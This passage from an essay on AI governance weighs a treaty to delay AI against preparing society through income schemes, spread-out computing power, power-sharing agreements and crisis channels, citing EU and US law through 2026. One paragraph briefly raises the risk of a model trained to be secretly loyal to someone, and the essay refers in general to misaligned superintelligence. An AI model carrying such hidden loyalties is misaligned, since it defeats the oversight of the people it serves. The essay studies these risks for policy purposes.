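The two strategies differ most in how much partial success is worth. A treaty to delay AI works only if several steps all succeed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both powers must want a deal, agree on terms, find nearly all the chips, and keep the deal through changes of government. If each step has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A campaign for preparation might instead pursue five separate measures, each with only a 40% chance. On average, two would succeed, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

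Delay can still be the better choice, because a long delay could do far more good than any single measure. With these numbers, it would have to do more than about 15 times as much good (2 ÷ 0.13). Whether it would depends mainly on how likely misaligned AI is, because a delay gives alignment researchers more time, while a payment scheme can't stop a misaligned superintelligence. Someone who expects such a system to kill everyone will think a delay easily does more good than 15 payment schemes, but someone who worries more about coups or unemployment may not.

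### Would governments use the time well?

The best evidence on whether governments would use a delay well is what they have done since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause and for new rules and institutions. By November 2026, governments had been given about 44 months to create them, more than seven times the length of the proposed pause.

| What the letter asked for | What governments had done by November 2026 |
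|---|---|
| Regulators dedicated to AI | The European Union had opened an AI Office. Britain and the United States had testing institutes, but these can't block a model |
| Tracking of powerful AI and large pools of computing power | Developers must notify the EU of their largest models. No international register of chips exists |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Required in the EU since August 2026, with a grace period until December for older systems |
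| Auditing and certification | The EU had postponed its main duties to 2027 and 2028 |
| Liability for harm | The EU had dropped a special law on AI, but its general product liability rules cover software from December 2026 |
| Public money for safety research | Some, including an initial £100 million from Britain |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Almost nothing |

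Governments started quickly. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm. President Biden had just ordered developers to report safety tests of their largest models. But President Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. At the AI summit in Paris the next month, neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement.

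The European Union went furthest. Its AI Act, proposed in 2021 and adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

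According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons for the postponement were that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The Commission had asked for the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the EU was getting the standards ready, not backing down. But TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions lobbying by American and European technology companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without solving this problem.

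The postponement also gives companies 16 more months to release high-risk systems that may never be subject to the duties. According to Legal 500, a system that is on the market before the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate rules cover systems for public authorities.

The parts of the Act that matter most for advanced AI did start on time. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties also strengthened the AI Office. For some AI systems, the office can now carry out inspections and charge companies up to 5% of their average daily turnover while they keep breaking the rules.

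Several US states passed their own AI laws because Congress had not acted. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which applies from January 2027. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

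So governments used the time mostly to make companies disclose more. They did little about lost incomes or seizures of power, and the rules don't limit how capable AI may become. This poor record isn't a fair test of a pause, because AI kept changing while officials wrote rules for it, and each government feared that strict rules would put its own companies behind. A treaty that ended the race would remove that fear, though governments might then feel less urgency to act. The EU at least set fixed new dates instead of waiting for the standards. A treaty to delay AI could likewise set deadlines for the reforms it is meant to allow time for.

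### What a pause might do to society

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Five of them directly concern the state of society.

If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A six-month pause in 2023 might well have had this effect. The best way to avoid this is to agree in advance on what would trigger a pause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a trigger for recognising the start of very rapid progress, which is the point when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Outsiders would have to measure this, because companies currently rate themselves. Still, pausing too early is a smaller mistake than pausing too late, because it wastes some time and goodwill, whereas a late pause may achieve nothing.

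Governments might also exempt national security from a pause, which would push AI from civilian companies into military projects. The public would know less about those projects, which might also be worse at alignment and more useful to someone planning a coup. There is a precedent for such an exemption in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing for decades. A pause could prevent the shift to military projects by covering every large group of chips, whoever owns them. Armies would resist, but American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases under New START.

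A recession is a more immediate danger. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although he thought that without it, lower interest rates would have made up part of the difference. If a pause made investors doubt that new data centres would pay off, share prices and construction could fall sharply. Bostrom worries that people would then see the world as a fight over limited resources. Supporters of a pause can reply that the economy grew before AI and that companies could keep using existing models, which most have barely started to do. A pause announced well in advance, with limits that rise on a schedule, would also be less of a shock. A recession still seems quite possible, and it would leave governments with less money for reforms.

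Enforcing a delay could threaten privacy, because a state that can find every forbidden AI project may also be able to find every dissident. However, inspectors can monitor chips rather than people, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries without needing to read anyone's messages. This approach could work for a few years, but a long pause would be much harder to reconcile with privacy than a short one, because AI projects would need fewer chips as training methods improved. MIRI's draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 advanced chips unmonitored. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, one chip will be able to do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and equally strict inspectors would have to track single chips. The draft's ban on research might slow this down, but enforcing it would require inspectors to question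 researchers.

The remaining danger is an overhang, in which progress held back by a pause comes all at once when it ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year and that better methods have the effect of another threefold increase, for a combined 13.5-fold. If a two-year pause stopped large training runs but not chip-making or research, a developer might afterwards make two years of growth in a single step, an increase of about 180-fold. The jump would probably be smaller, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them. Governments could reduce it further by limiting chips and research during the pause and by raising the permitted size of training runs gradually afterwards.

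Forethought's paper suggests that faster research on training methods now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, so change would peak at a slower pace. But the peak would also come sooner, which would do more harm than good if the most important preparations haven't started.

Each of the five dangers has a reasonable response, but the responses conflict. Limiting chips to prevent an overhang makes a recession more likely, and inspecting armies as well as companies requires a more powerful inspectorate. Rules that do less harm to the economy tend to leave more computing power available for a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

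The dangers also depend on who pauses. Bostrom thinks the safest pause is for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of militarisation and bureaucracy. An international ban could last longest, but it might become permanent or lead towards a totalitarian world government. The pause he considers safest lasts only a few months, which is awkward for anyone who wants a delay for the sake of social reform.

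### The preparations that come first

If repairing society takes decades and a long pause is unlikely, it makes sense to focus on a few measures that prevent irreversible harm or can't wait until after advanced AI arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes three such measures: spreading control of computing power, making powerful people accountable, and agreeing to share power before anyone knows who will have it. Two other measures, an income scheme and a crisis channel, have good precedents.

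Computing power matters because whoever controls most of it could run most of the world's AI workers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China 15%. Forethought wants data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry spread across democratic countries, and wants many parties to have access to the best models. The chip industry is already partly spread out, since the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and most are made in Taiwan. An American president therefore couldn't easily expand the supply alone. Spreading the industry further is slow because factories take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced one in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. Data centres can be built faster, and contracts that guarantee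 other countries a share of their use take even less time.

Access within a country also matters. If only the president's staff or a company's directors had the best AI, courts, legislators and journalists could hardly check how they used it. Many officials doing sensitive work can't easily use the best models, partly because of procurement and security rules. Governments could change those rules and begin training staff now.

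Accountability depends partly on who has leverage over the people in charge. AI researchers have a lot of it now because companies can't easily replace them. Forethought suggests that these researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses agreed lines. They would need to organize soon, because they lose this leverage once AI can do their jobs.

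Two cases show that employees have strong leverage over AI companies, but that they can use it to shield a leader from being held to account. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days they had forced the board to take him back.

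AI systems could also make a coup harder to carry out by refusing to help. Companies write documents that describe how their models should behave, and these could specify what a model does if a president's order conflicts with the constitution. One company could write such a rule within weeks, without a treaty or a new law. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the company had trained the model to follow the rule and hadn't made it secretly loyal to someone.

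In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that an early agreement to share power is like insurance. They say most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They also argue that, in fairness, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI should get a share of the benefit from superintelligence, because she bears her share of the risk.

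OpenAI's history suggests that such promises can weaken quickly. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, it removed the cap. The nonprofit kept formal control and a stake of about 26%, but it lost its claim to all returns above the cap, which would have mattered most if OpenAI became enormously successful. A similar promise in law, or in a contract with many other parties, would have been harder to change.

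A government could set up an income scheme before people need it, even if it can't yet afford generous payments. It could write the law, register people and test the payments now, and let the amount depend on how much the economy grows. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving each person in the world $40,000 a year out of 5% of global output would require a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. In 2017, the same 5% would have come to about $530 per person.

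The scheme could start automatically, for example when the share of adults in work falls by five percentage points within two years. American law has worked in a similar way since 1970, providing extra weeks of unemployment benefit once a state's unemployment passes a set level. This partly answers Karnofsky's doubt about building a safety net in advance, since preparing one costs little if mass unemployment never comes. Agreeing who pays is harder. Companies may resist less if the tax falls only on very large profits that none of them yet makes, and here too agreement gets harder once it is clear which companies will pay.

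A crisis channel is the quickest of the five to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement for a direct line in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working ten weeks later. The new channel between the United States and China for AI incidents will help only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials could reduce the risk of an unanswered call by naming the people on duty, agreeing what counts as an incident, and holding regular drills.

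All five could make some progress by 2030, but none is certain to work. They mainly protect people from other people, not from misaligned AI.

### How each strategy helps the other

Preparation can make a delay easier to agree on. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, a country that scores −10 for being left behind should hold back only if it is about 85% confident that its rival will too. If a power-sharing agreement raises that score to −2, the country needs only 60% confidence. Neither government has to trust the other more than before, because each has less to lose if it is wrong. But both have to believe that the winner would keep the agreement.

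An income scheme could also weaken public opposition to a slowdown, provided the money comes from general taxes or a reserve fund instead of AI profits.

Delay helps society prepare mainly by giving it more time. If advanced AI arrived in 2040 instead of 2030, governments that started now could complete a treaty like New START, and probably an international tax, rather than only begin them. An agreement to inspect data centres would also give the two governments practice in working together, which might help with other agreements.

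Some measures would both delay AI a little and help prepare society. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Governments might adopt these measures for ordinary reasons, but the measures would probably also slow AI slightly. Mandatory safety tests before release would have a similar effect. Forethought's paper warns that such rules probably need international agreement, because otherwise they give countries without them an advantage.

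### Where they compete

The clearest conflict is over chips. Spreading computing power makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also means that more governments have to join a treaty and inspectors have to visit more sites. One compromise would be to keep the chips in a few inspected places but spread ownership and access. For example, several countries could jointly own a data centre that none of them could use secretly.

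Both strategies also need politicians' attention, and a legislature may pass only one important AI law in several years. Bostrom fears that calls for a pause could unite AI companies and their supporters against all safety measures. But more moderate proposals can also provoke opposition. In 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI law, which required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but not to pause.

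Demanding strict measures sometimes helps even when the demand fails. After California's governor vetoed the strict bill in 2024, he appointed experts whose advice shaped the milder law he signed the next year. The defeated bill had drawn attention to the subject and made its successor look reasonable by comparison. Bostrom likewise accepts that a failed call for a pause might bring in more money for safety research or lead people to prepare more seriously. California is only one case, though, and a failed campaign can also use up goodwill. If people call for a pause, nobody pauses and no disaster follows, the next warning may be easier to dismiss.

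Supporters of delay and supporters of preparation compete least for attention over measures that both need. A government could use a register of large chip clusters to see who could dominate others with AI, and treaty inspectors would need the same information. Reports of serious incidents help officials write better rules and could show when a pause has become urgent. Campaigners who disagree about delay could support both measures now without settling how long to delay AI.
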